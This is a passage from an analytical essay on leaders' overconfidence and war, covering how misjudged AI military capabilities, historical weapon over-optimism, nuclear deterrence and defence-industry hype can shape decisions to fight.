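Like Jervis, Friedman warns that a reasonable judgment can turn out to be wrong. Historians who start from a disaster struggle to recognise when a judgment was reasonable, because they already know which of the many warnings to look for.

Studying only crises that ended in war can even make leaders look overconfident when they are not. Suppose 100 leaders each have a true 50 percent chance of winning a war, and their estimates of that chance are unbiased, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each goes to war only if their own estimate is at least 60 percent. About 16 of them fight, having given themselves a 65 percent chance on average, and about 8 of those win. Anyone who studied only these wars would miss the other 84 leaders, who put their chances at 47 percent on average, and would conclude that leaders overrate their chances by 15 points.

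The eight defeats will also attract more attention than the eight victories. Johnson credits George Washington's confidence with helping him win, but if the British had captured Washington in 1776, people today would probably cite that confidence as a warning.

Counting every war avoids part of this problem. Lindley and Schildkraut found that initiators won 55 percent of 79 large wars between 1815 and 1991. The figure was 43 percent for the 47 wars since 1900 and 33 percent for the 23 since 1945, so initiators must have won more than 70 percent of the wars before 1900. Lindley and Schildkraut assume that states start wars intending to win, so they treat initiators' defeats as signs of miscalculation.

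But a state may sensibly fight at poor odds if the alternative is worse, as Japan did in 1904. Whether initiators were overconfident depends on the odds they gave themselves. If all of them since 1945 had an even chance of winning and knew it, a record this poor would occur about one time in ten. If they correctly believed they had a 70 percent chance, it would occur about once in two thousand times. The record is therefore either weak or very strong evidence of overconfidence, depending on what odds the initiators expected, which the win rate does not show. The decline in the win rate is hard to explain by human nature alone, since people have not changed much since the nineteenth century. Perhaps wars have become harder to win and leaders have been slow to notice.

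Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that if governments settle whenever they can foresee what a war would bring, the wars that do occur come from things they could not foresee. On that view, scholars may be able to say what makes war more likely in general but not why a particular war began.

### Estimates from before the outcome

A better test would use estimates from before the fighting and include crises that ended peacefully. It would also separately record what leaders privately expected of the fighting, the political result and the cost, ideally on both sides.

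It would also need a fair standard of comparison, since the true odds are unknown. Friedman and Zeckhauser propose "relative foresight", which compares how well leaders anticipated the consequences of their choices with how well other people with similar information did at the time. The Bush administration does badly by this standard, because other officials with access to the same government's information were less sure that Iraq would be stable. Hindsight can distort this comparison too, because a large government contains so many opinions that somebody will have predicted almost any disaster. Researchers should therefore choose whose views to compare before they look at who was right.

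Schub's study of Cold War documents comes closest to such a test. He identified 44 occasions from the Eisenhower through the Ford administrations when the United States could have used force, including the Cuban missile crisis and other crises that did not become wars. He then collected about 850 declassified texts, mostly transcripts of private meetings and memos, and used the speakers' words to measure how certain they were. State Department officials expressed more uncertainty than others discussing the same crisis. Greater certainty was associated with peace when these officials played a large part, as bargaining theory predicts, but with conflict when presidents sidelined them.

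Schub's study is evidence that unjustified certainty is dangerous, and it does not depend on anyone's memory of what they had expected. However, Schub infers that the certainty was unjustified from diplomats' absence and did not check it against a known probability. The influence might also run the other way, because a president who has already decided to attack has a reason to stop inviting doubters. *Informing the Leader*, a later study of 5,400 texts from American crises of the Cold War, makes this somewhat less likely. It found that the office an adviser held affected the information and uncertainty they conveyed but not the policy they recommended. If diplomats were no more opposed to force than other advisers, a president bent on war had less reason to exclude them. All of this evidence comes from the United States, so it cannot show whether both sides in a crisis were too certain at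 once.

Some researchers infer leaders' confidence from their backgrounds instead of their private papers. Williams, in *Misperception*, sets out the hypothesis that leaders with military training but no combat experience will start more disputes, because they know the theory of war but not its hardships. Background is easy to measure for hundreds of leaders, but those with only training might differ from combat veterans in many ways besides confidence.

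Muhammet Bas and Schub systematically tested whether private information leads to conflict by studying secret alliances, which give a state good reason to be more optimistic than its rival expects. They found that conflict was more likely when a state's secret allies were more numerous or more powerful than its opponents had anticipated. Disagreement based on private information therefore does seem to cause some wars, as Fearon's theory implies, and any estimate of how much overconfidence contributes to war has to allow for this.

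Bas and Schub also found that states are on average more cautious when the outcome of a war is harder to predict. Johnson and Fowler's model predicts the opposite when the prize is valuable. The two results are compatible if most disputes are over prizes too small to justify the losses, or if uncertainty makes governments careful only when they notice it. A government that is too sure of its estimates may not notice it.

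## Why untested AI capabilities are easy to misjudge

Governments can count a rival's warships in satellite photographs and estimate fairly well what their guns can do, but they cannot assess a targeting algorithm this way. An update may change its performance overnight, and the data centre that runs it may look just like one used for customer service. Rendall and colleagues call today's assessments of AI imprecise, unscientific and often wrong.

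### What outsiders can see

Computing hardware is the easiest part of an AI programme to observe, because few companies can make the most advanced chips and large data centres need a great deal of electricity. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), thinks that states can already estimate roughly how much computing power their rivals have. But a country can run data centres abroad, and a count of chips does not show what they are being used for. A developer with better algorithms can also get more out of the same chips. In the same volume, the political scientist Sarah Kreps points out that much of the progress is in datasets and private code, where outsiders can hardly judge it.

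Developers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks, to compare AI systems. A high score shows that a system can do those tasks, but it is much weaker evidence of how the system would perform against an enemy who is trying to make it fail.

Herbert Lin's *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026) describes an experimental American algorithm for recognising missiles. Its training data came from one sensor that had viewed a single missile at a slant. When testers showed it several missiles from almost directly above, it was right only about 25 percent of the time, and it reported 90 percent confidence in its wrong answers. The change in viewing angle and number of missiles was enough to cause these errors without any enemy interference.

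Another system, for guarding a perimeter, had learned to recognise people by the way they move. A squad of US marines got past it by hiding under cardboard boxes, holding a small tree in front of themselves and turning somersaults for more than 1,000 feet. The system would presumably have scored well on a test with people who walked normally. Its developers could add somersaulting marines to the training data, but the next squad would then try something else. (Lin also lists military AI that works, such as software that predicts breakdowns in more than 3,000 Air Force aircraft. That software has an easier job, since engine parts do not wear out in new ways to fool it.)

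Secrecy makes the problem worse. An air force may watch its drones hit their targets hundreds of times on its own test range, but it does not see the jammer that the enemy is saving for the war. The enemy is in the same position, so each side has plenty of evidence that its own systems work and little about what will stop them. Rendall and colleagues add that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces.

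### From uncertainty to optimism

The difficulty of judging untested capabilities does not explain why estimates should be too high. Suppose two equally strong states, A and B, each have a new AI targeting system and a countermeasure to the other's. Each system raises its owner's chance of winning by 24 percentage points if the enemy's countermeasure fails, and has no effect if it works. Each countermeasure is as likely to work as to fail. A's true chance of winning could be 26, 50 or 74 percent, and nobody knows which. But a careful government will add 12 points for its own system, subtract 12 for the enemy's and estimate 50 percent. If both governments reason this way, they can still reach a settlement, even though they are very unsure how a war would go.

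Now suppose that each side allows for its own countermeasure failing but forgets that the enemy has one. It adds the full 24 points for its own system, subtracts 12 for the enemy's, and puts its chances of winning at 62 percent. The two sides' estimates of either side's chances now differ by 24 points. If war would cost each of them a tenth of the prize's value, as in the earlier examples, no deal is acceptable to both. They were just as uncertain in the first case, but now each assumes that the enemy cannot counter its system.

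Secret knowledge could produce the same figure. A government that knows its countermeasure works has no reason to lower its estimate to account for the enemy's system. It adds 12 points for its own system and correctly arrives at 62 percent. As with the two generals, an outsider who hears only the estimate can't tell whether the government has secret knowledge or has overlooked the enemy's secret.

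Lin suggests why people might overlook the enemy's countermeasures, apart from the reasons officials and companies have to oversell a weapon. People tend to judge from the information in front of them and neglect what is missing. A briefing on a new interceptor may show the missiles it hit but not the decoys it has never been tested against. People also accept a welcome claim if the evidence allows it, but accept an unwelcome one only if the evidence compels them to. When the evidence is thin, an official can therefore nearly always believe the welcome claim and reject the unwelcome one.

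But doubt can also make governments more careful. Fearon argues in his chapter of the Perry World House volume that the threat of hacking should weaken confidence in almost any complex military operation, because commanders cannot know whether their systems will work when needed. He thinks this could be a mild force for peace if both sides feel it about equally. This fits Bas and Schub's finding that states are on average more cautious when a war's outcome is harder to predict. Kreps expects a third reaction, in which states that cannot tell what a rival has assume the worst. Since the same lack of information can lead to caution, optimism or fear, anyone who predicts optimism has to show that leaders are ignoring the enemy's response.

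### Weapons that were going to change war

American leaders have a long record of overconfidence in untested missile defences. In 1961 the US Army's director of research told Congress that no competent technical person he knew questioned any part of Nike Zeus, a planned defence against Soviet nuclear missiles. Five years later the Secretary of the Army said of its successor that "all major engineering problems have been solved". The United States opened one operational site, in North Dakota, in 1975, and closed it within months because of the expense and doubts that the system could stop a large attack. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative later spent tens of billions of dollars on missile defence and, according to Lin, deployed no defensive weapons.

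The US Navy's rail gun used electricity instead of explosives to fire projectiles. In tests it fired them at hypersonic speeds, and officials spoke of a revolution in naval gunnery. But the barrel wore out quickly, the gun fired slowly because each shot took so much power, and ships could not generate enough electricity. These problems arose without any enemy action. The Navy cancelled the programme in 2021 after about fifteen years and $500 million. People had taken the speed of the projectiles in tests to mean that the gun would soon be a useful weapon at sea.

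The airborne laser was a large chemical laser in a modified Boeing 747, meant to destroy ballistic missiles just after launch. A Secretary of the Air Force said it might belong in the same class as the atomic bomb and the microchip. Robert Gates, who was Secretary of Defense as the programme wound down, objected that a fleet of 747s would have had to circle slowly inside enemy airspace, waiting for a launch. Even if the laser had worked perfectly, the plan would have failed if the enemy attacked these large, slow aircraft. The military put the aircraft into storage in 2011.

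Missiles with multiple warheads worked, but American leaders misjudged how long their advantage would last. In the early 1970s the United States began to deploy missiles that could each strike several separate targets. Its leaders expected to keep their lead in making small warheads for a generation, and in 1971 the Secretary of Defense called the technology the last frontier of American advantage in strategic nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union soon built its own version. Because Soviet missiles were bigger and could carry more warheads, the United States had helped to start a competition in which its rival had an edge.

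The result was dangerous for both sides because, in a crisis, each would have had a reason to fire before it lost its missiles. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, neither side has enough to destroy the other's force. If each carries ten, the side that fires first needs only 200 missiles and keeps the other 800.

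Lin uses the physicist Herbert York's term "the fallacy of the last move" for the belief that a new weapon will bring a lasting advantage, as if the enemy would not respond. This fallacy can produce overconfidence about a war even when the weapon works as promised, because the estimate is out of date once the enemy adapts. A government could make this mistake about an AI system that wins every exercise this year.

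This history is limited evidence about war. Lin chose cases to show that optimism can be excessive, so they can't be used to estimate how often it is. He grants that precision weapons and stealth aircraft helped win the 1991 Gulf War quickly. His cases are about buying weapons, and none of these weapons led the United States to start a war. A defence ministry can waste $500 million on a gun and still give its government a realistic assessment of its existing forces. The cases do show that experienced officials can sincerely mistake a successful trial for a military advantage, which is the mistake that would matter in a crisis.

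### A war over an advance that never comes

Exaggerated claims about AI can also cause a war if the rival believes them. Suppose A and B dispute a province that brings in the same revenue every year. Each values next year's revenue at 0.9 of this year's. If the province is worth 1 in total, this year's revenue accounts for 0.1 and all later years' revenue for 0.9. A would have an even chance of winning a war today, the winner would keep the province for good, and war would cost each side 0.1. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.40 to B.

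If B waits, it can get at most the whole revenue this year, worth 0.1. Its share after that depends on how strong A becomes. Suppose AI will raise A's chance of winning to 0.8. From next year A will accept no less than 0.7 of the revenue, which leaves at most 0.3 for B. Waiting is worth at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, so B does better by fighting now. A might promise to ask for less later, but nobody could hold A to that promise, which is the problem of shifting power that Fearon and Powell describe.

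If AI will raise A's chance to only 0.6, A will later settle for 0.5 of the revenue, and waiting is worth up to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 to B. The table gives B's results for several beliefs about A's future strength. The last column shows the results if the two sides split the savings from avoiding war equally from next year.

| What B thinks A's chance will become | Fighting now | Waiting, on the best later terms | Waiting, on middling later terms |
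|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

If the true figure is 0.6 but B believes 0.8, B will start a war that a correct estimate could have prevented. (B might fight even at 0.6 if it expected A to drive the hardest possible bargain later, since waiting would then be worth only 0.37.) B judges its present chances correctly but is too pessimistic about the future, so it is not overconfident. But its estimate may have come from A's generals and companies, who were trying to impress an audience at home. The defence analyst Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House volume, warns that a state might attack to stop a rival's "real or imagined progress" in AI.

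If only A believes the exaggeration, the likely result is delay. A expects at least 0.7 of the revenue from next year on, so waiting is worth 0.68 to it even if it gets only half of the revenue this year. B would concede no more than 0.6 of the province in a permanent settlement now, so A has no reason to sign one. It has no reason to fight today either, since that is worth only 0.40 to it. If the advance then raises A's chance to 0.6 while A still believes it is 0.8, B will concede up to 0.7, exactly the least A will accept. They could not settle if the exaggeration were any greater. A can use the delay to find out what its AI can really do, and the danger remains only if it does not.

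Secrecy makes a rival's capabilities harder to judge. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) shows that if a state's military investments are perfectly visible, the threat of preventive war deters it from trying to shift the balance of power, and peace holds. If the state can hide its investments, it may be tempted to shift the balance before its rival can respond, and the rival may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro apply this to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 and reject the common view that misperception caused it.

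Friedman writes in *War and Chance* that American analysts overestimated the chance that Saddam Hussein was pursuing weapons of mass destruction. A government can reach a wrong estimate by reasonable steps when a rival may be hiding something, and hidden investment in an AI race would be even harder to find than a weapons programme. Levy notes that small shifts in power are most likely to provoke an attack when they cross a clear threshold, above all the acquisition of nuclear weapons. AI has no equally clear threshold, so a worried rival might never be sure whether it was too early or too late to strike.

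Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that such a war would happen. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack on data centres might not stop a rival's programme, and both of the leading AI powers, the United States and China, have nuclear weapons. The example supports the last point, because if war now or later would reduce each side's payoff by more than about 0.21, B could do better by waiting, even if it were certain to lose any later war. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and they think a visible explosion in a rival's AI capabilities might lead a government to take that risk again.

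A small reassurance may be enough to keep the peace. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that a leading state could prevent an attack just by making its rivals more confident that it would not override their interests. In the example, B will wait if it expects a third of the later revenue, only slightly more than the 0.3 that A would concede at a strength of 0.8.

### When AI moves faster than expected

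Governments can also underestimate AI. Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher thought it would take about 45 years for an algorithm to do mathematical research. AI was doing such research by 2026. Rendall and colleagues observe that experts also now expect AI to match people at most tasks much sooner than they previously forecast.

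Horowitz describes how people first trust a new technology too much and then, after some disappointments, trust it too little while it keeps improving. He calls the second stage a "trust gap". In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although better breech-loading ones were ready. Lin gives GPS as a similar example. In 1977 government auditors doubted that the military had shown that it needed GPS, and in 1991 a portable receiver weighed eight kilograms. The US military now worries that it depends on GPS too much.

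Pessimism about untested AI can make war more or less likely, depending on whose AI a government underrates. If it underrates its own, it may concede more than it has to. If it underrates the enemy's, it will be too hopeful about how a war would go, even if it never believed an exaggerated claim about the technology. A general staff that dismissed all military AI as hype would make both mistakes, and would be overconfident on balance if the enemy had the better systems.

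Fast progress in AI research is consistent with Lin's record of weapons that were slow to develop or failed. Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm requires factories, training, and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. Forecasters may therefore be too cautious about what AI can do in a laboratory and too hopeful about what an army can do with it two years later. The gap between laboratory and military capability should be smallest where a discovery is useful almost immediately, as in codebreaking.

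### A secret that both sides know exists

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had independently found flaws in some of the cryptography the internet relies on. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they had been there from the start. The companies had told the US government, and said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards for resisting quantum computers were not affected. They did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings had already unsettled the markets.

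Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described much less serious results in late July. One attack greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another worked on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use. An estimate of AI's codebreaking ability based on the July paper would have been badly out of date a little over four months later.

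American officials know things about a possible source of strength that other governments do not, which is private information in Fearon's sense. They have good reason to keep the details secret, because a rival that learned them could repair its systems or use the same weaknesses itself. If those officials thought they had a better chance of reading an enemy's messages than outsiders supposed, they might be right, and that belief alone would not make them overconfident.

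A government that planned to exploit weaknesses in cryptography would still have to consider what the enemy knows. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which makes it more likely that someone else has found them or soon will, and according to the joint statement, American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Any weakness in widely used cryptography also exposes American systems. The advantage will not last, because a foreign government that read the announcement can start moving its systems to the newer standards, as Anthropic and OpenAI plan to do by the first half of 2027. Treating the discovery as a lasting military lead would repeat the fallacy of the last move. There is no public evidence that any government has done so.

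### Submarines, mobile missiles and countermeasures

The largest claims about AI and war concern nuclear deterrence. A country with nuclear weapons deters an attack if enough of them would survive to strike back, so it hides some on submarines and moves others around on trucks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that a large lead in AI could put this deterrence at risk. According to Horowitz, drones could watch roads while algorithms combine data from many sources to follow missile trucks almost in real time, and sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could warn of passing submarines.

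Fearon thinks that no attacker could make such an attack reliable. The attacker would have to find and destroy nearly everything at once, and could never rehearse the operation. Suppose there are 100 targets and each strike succeeds or fails independently. If each strike has a 99.9 percent chance of success, the attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying every target. If each has a 99 percent chance, the attacker's chance falls to 37 percent. In this example, misjudging the success rate of a single strike by less than one percentage point means misjudging that of the whole attack by more than 50, and it would take hundreds of realistic trials to tell the two single-strike rates apart.

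The defender can also make the attacker's task harder. Nine decoys for every real launcher would turn 100 targets into 1,000. Commanders can choose routes by a physical process like a coin toss, which no AI can predict without information it cannot get. They can also disconnect their control systems from outside networks. If AI made the oceans transparent, submarines could move to large lakes such as Superior or Baikal, out of reach of the forces that hunt them. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb smuggled into a port. Russia has already responded to American missile defences by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

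Horowitz shares many of these doubts. A missile truck will have moved by the time a weapon arrives, and small underwater drones have too little power and communicate too poorly to follow submarines reliably. He adds that the risk would be greater if AI and related technologies, such as batteries, advanced faster than most experts assume.

Fearon expected that encryption, together with printed tables of random codes, could protect communications with nuclear forces. The December announcement bears on this part of his case because some encryption has turned out to be weaker than experts thought. The printed tables still work, since they do not depend on a mathematical problem being hard, but they protect only the forces that use them.

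Rendall and colleagues object more fundamentally that people may be unable to foresee what a superintelligence could do, much as gorillas could not foresee how humans might defeat them. Fearon anticipates this objection, arguing that if we allow AI any power that physics permits, we can imagine endless threats and no useful policy for any of them. His argument is the stronger guide to the next several years because it rests on physical obstacles that an attacker would have to overcome one by one. It is weaker if a defender is slow to put planned countermeasures, such as decoys and separate networks, in place.

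Leaders' beliefs about AI capabilities can affect their decisions even when those beliefs are wrong. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely, because a sensible leader would see how much could go wrong. A leader who is too certain of their own estimates might not see this, and without a real test, nothing would correct the mistake. Fearon is more worried about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

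The preventive-war example shows how strong that fear could be. If B believes that AI will let A defeat it later at no loss to A, waiting is worth at most the 0.1 B can get this year, and B will prefer to fight now unless it expects the damage it suffers from war to exceed 0.4. B might also protect itself without attacking, by preparing to launch its missiles as soon as it detects an attack or by letting local commanders decide. Horowitz lists both as responses to the fear of losing a war too quickly to react. Either would leave less time to discover that a warning was false.

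## How technology-sector optimism reaches governments

Few presidents or prime ministers will ever watch a test of an AI weapon. Information about it usually reaches them through several people, the first of whom often worked for the company that makes the weapon.

### From a demonstration to an estimate of victory

Suppose a company shows officials an AI system that shoots down drones, and it destroys 95 out of 100 on a clear day the company picked. At night and in rain, it would destroy 80. Once soldiers had it, it would be broken or switched off a quarter of the time, which would lower the figure to 60. In a war, the enemy would redesign its drones and halve the figure to 30.

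The 95 figure can reach the head of government without anybody lying. The company puts it in a bid, and officials copy it into a contract. A strategy document then turns it into a promise of superiority, and a minister hears that the army can counter drones.

| Step | What drops out | Who could restore it | Drones destroyed, once restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration to contract | Test conditions | Independent testers | 80 |
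| Contract to strategy document | Failures in daily use | The soldiers who operate the system | 60 |
| Strategy document to leader's estimate | The enemy's adaptation | Intelligence analysts, and officers who play the enemy in exercises | 30 |

Suppose two equally strong states each have such a system. A perfect system would add 20 percentage points to its owner's chance of winning, and a less effective one would add proportionally less. Each government thinks its own system is 95 percent effective, which would add 19 points. It correctly rates the enemy's at 30 percent, worth 6 points, because its own engineers designed the drones that get past it. Each government therefore puts its chance of winning at 63 percent, when it is really 50 percent.

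The two governments overestimate their chances by a combined 26 points, more than the 20-point limit for a deal in the earlier bargaining example. If both had used the 60 percent that their own soldiers could have reported, each would have put its chances at 56 percent, and they could still have settled.

Outsiders can seldom check military systems, so the best-documented gaps between claimed and actual performance come from hospitals. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) compares developers' claims with independent tests. Epic, a medical software company, reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 for a model that predicts sepsis, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and got 0.63. At a working alert setting, it missed two thirds of the patients who had sepsis.

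Microsoft advertised that its DAX Copilot, which drafts doctors' notes, saved five minutes per patient visit. In a randomised trial with 238 physicians, DAX made no significant difference to the time they spent on notes. The advertised figure covered more of a doctor's work than the trial measured, and doctors used the tools tested in only about a third of visits. But a buyer who sees only the advertised figure can be misled because they don't know what it covers or how often doctors will use the software. A weapon can fall even further short of its advertised performance because, unlike the hospitals' software, it faces an enemy trying to make it fail.

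### Why people inside the system believe it

In *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, Lin traces exaggerated hopes to individual psychology, the culture of the American military and competition among its organisations. One psychological cause is the planning fallacy, the habit of imagining a project going well instead of checking how similar projects went. Lin's example is a team that expects to deploy a $175 billion missile shield in three years, although earlier programmes ran billions over budget and some delivered nothing.

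Motivated reasoning then leads people to discount bad news about the plan, because they demand stronger evidence for unwelcome claims than for welcome ones. Developers of a laser weapon may credit their own skill for its early hits and blame the weather for its misses. They can therefore remain sincerely hopeful even after the weapon has failed many times.

The cultural cause is the attitude soldiers call "can-do". It helps in battle, where a unit that gives up easily will lose, but in an engineering review it makes the person who mentions a problem look disloyal. The US Army spent at least $19 billion on Future Combat Systems, a plan to link lighter vehicles, robots and sensors, before giving it up. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, studied the programme and found a belief that managers had to "maintain a positive attitude" to keep people motivated. The general in charge of President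 Reagan's missile defence programme, which never deployed a weapon, had said that "we can do just about anything, technically, if we just decide to do it".

Organisations also give people reasons to exaggerate that don't depend on what they believe. The Army, Navy and Air Force compete for the same money, and Lin repeats a joke from the services that Russia or China may be the navy's adversary, but its true enemy is the air force. A programme that loses its funding has no chance to show that it works, and a manager who is frank about delays may lose the budget to a less frank rival.

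These causes can all operate without any company's help. Heidi Demarest, Tyler Jost and Robert Schub, whom Lin cites, studied officials' optimism about cyber coercion, the use of cyberattacks to force a rival to give way. They found that military culture, rather than cyber expertise, was an important source of that optimism. Companies may often be supplying claims to people who already want to believe them.

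### Believers and sellers

A sales pitch can make officials sincerely overconfident even when the person making it is not. Suppose a programme manager tells her deputy that a laser will take six years, but tells Congress that it will be ready in three. Her own estimate is realistic, but a senator who repeats the three-year figure in good faith holds a belief that the evidence does not support.

Lin calls her kind of statement "staged optimism" and says outsiders usually cannot tell it from sincere optimism. One way to tell them apart is to reward accuracy, because a seller will then give a lower figure and a believer will not.

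In *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) asked 6,594 American firms, most of them small, to forecast their next quarter's revenue. Founders or chief executives gave most of the answers, which the researchers checked against records from the company that processed the firms' payments. The forecasts were 16 percent too high on average, and only 18 percent came within a tenth of the true figure. The researchers then randomly varied the reward for getting that close. Average optimism fell by about three quarters among firms offered the top reward of $400.

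The owners could therefore drop much of their optimism when it cost them money. They had nothing to sell to the researchers, so the optimism was not plain salesmanship. Bloom and colleagues suggest that some owners stay optimistic to motivate themselves, their employees and their investors. The rewards did less to improve accuracy. Each extra $100 raised the share of forecasts that came close by only 0.9 percentage points, because most of the error differed from firm to firm. The improvement had disappeared by the next survey.

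Listeners who know they are hearing a sales pitch can discount it, but not very precisely. According to Vlerick Business School's *Founders are more cautious in their financial forecasts for investors than non-founders*, founders' forecasts for investors were 15 percent too high on average, and non-founders' were 27 percent too high. Suppose a founder and a non-founder each run a firm that will earn 100, and they forecast 115 and 127. An investor who cuts every forecast by a fifth will expect 92 from the founder's firm and about 102 from the other, so the more candid executive looks worse. A ministry that discounts every bid by the same proportion likewise gives companies a reason to inflate their claims.

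Vlerick researchers found that over-optimism did not help entrepreneurs get further funding, and that investors tended to regard the most optimistic as risky. Investors can check forecasts against actual revenues every year, whereas a defence ministry may wait decades for a war that would test its suppliers' forecasts.

### What founders and developers expect

The classic evidence on founders' optimism is a survey from 1985, before there was much of an AI industry. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, asked 2,994 new business owners in the United States for the odds that their business would succeed. Eighty-one percent gave odds of at least seven in ten, and a third gave ten in ten. On average, they gave their own business odds of 8.1 in ten but "any business like yours" only 5.9.

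Earlier studies had found that between 50 and 71 percent of businesses closed or changed hands within five years, which makes the owners' figure of 8.1 look far too high. The comparison is rough, because an owner who sells at a profit has succeeded, and the owners in the survey had typically already been in business for a year. The gap between 8.1 and 5.9 could also be partly justified if these owners were better than their competitors. But poorly prepared owners were just as optimistic as well-prepared ones, which is harder to justify. If the high figures had come from real knowledge of their own prospects, the two groups should have differed.

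Almost half of these businesses were shops, and technology firms seem to survive more often than most. The survey therefore supports a general point about people who have put their savings and 60 hours a week into a venture. Cooper and colleagues suspect that owners talk up a choice once they have made it, as the gamblers at the Vancouver racetrack did after placing their bets.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial that is closer to the subject. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. The programmers listed the tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether to allow AI for each task.

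The programmers in the study expected AI to cut the time they spent on tasks by 24 percent, but it increased that time by 19 percent. Afterward, they still believed that AI had saved them 20 percent of their time. Experts' forecasts before the study were no more accurate. Economists predicted a saving of 39 percent and machine-learning specialists 38 percent.

The programmers misjudged a tool after using it for months on their own work, and a general judging a targeting system has much less evidence to rely on. But the trial was small, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. The tools also date from the first half of 2025, which makes them old by AI standards.

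METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools. Tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI for ten of the original programmers and 4 percent less for 47 new ones, though both results are consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers refused to do half their work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent said they kept some tasks out of the study to avoid doing them by hand. The early slowdown is therefore no guide to how AI affects programmers now, but it remains good evidence that people can badly misjudge how a tool affects their work.

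In a survey of 349 technical workers, including 48 founders and managers, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent thought AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR was able to check the published work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

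People sometimes underestimate how much AI helps. In another trial that Lobentanzer describes, programmers who built a simple web server with AI finished 56 percent faster but thought they had been only about 35 percent faster. Perhaps people underrate AI on short, standard jobs and overrate it on complicated ones that involve a lot of context. If so, they would overrate it in a military campaign, which is a complicated job, but two trials are not enough to establish the pattern.

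### Claims of a decisive advantage

Arms companies have long described their products as revolutionary. Lockheed Martin calls hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, "a game-changer for national security". Lin observes that Ukraine has shot down many of Russia's hypersonic missiles, and that those that got through did little more damage than ordinary ballistic missiles.

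Newer defence companies develop products with their own money and promise software that they can update in weeks. They point to Ukraine's cheap drones as proof that this approach works. Because they risk their own capital, they have reason to be realistic about what they can build, but also to sell it early. Their critics reply that the software does not provide the Western intelligence, steady supplies and experienced operators that Ukraine also relied on.

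*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes two such products. Palantir advertises MetaConstellation, which combines satellite images, radar and other data, and answers officers' questions in plain English. Clearview AI has offered Ukraine a facial recognition system built partly on what the company says are two billion images from Russian social media, though the system's reliability is unclear. Wood and colleagues add that journalists, who could have asked about failure rates, often seem to repeat Palantir's marketing without examining it.

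These companies promise better tools, which are far from enough to ensure victory. Officials often make larger claims. David Sacks, a technology investor who became President Trump's adviser on AI, has said that AI could "alter the balance of power in the world". Lin reads such statements as declarations of priority, since the speakers are not reporting test results.

The fullest example is the AI strategy that the US Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued on 9 January, the month before the war with Iran began. Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it at the rocket company SpaceX (Annett and Giordano, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*). In the memo, Hegseth tells the armed forces that "speed wins" and wants them to have the newest AI models within 30 days of public release. He also writes that the "risks of not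 moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which seems to mean that a late system is worse than one that doesn't do exactly what its users intend.

The Department of War said in its press release *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* that AI systems will "guarantee decision superiority and warfighting advantage". Nobody can guarantee an advantage over an enemy who is also buying AI, and no test result could support that promise.

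In the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, issued under the January memo, Secretary Troy Meink tells leaders that carrying out the strategy successfully "is not optional". An officer who finds that a system doesn't work will have to report this to superiors who have committed in writing to its success.

### The case for moving fast

Hegseth's approach has a serious defence. If rivals are adopting AI quickly, a military that waits for perfect systems may fall behind, and a visible lead may discourage an attack. If both sides recognise the lead, it only shifts the range of settlements they would both accept in favour of the stronger side, which may be what the United States wants.

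A claimed military advantage in AI can influence a rival only if the rival believes in it. Fearon's account of bluffing implies that a press release will not persuade the rival. Systems it can watch in exercises are more convincing. The danger is that a government's own cabinet may believe boasts that a foreign general staff dismisses.

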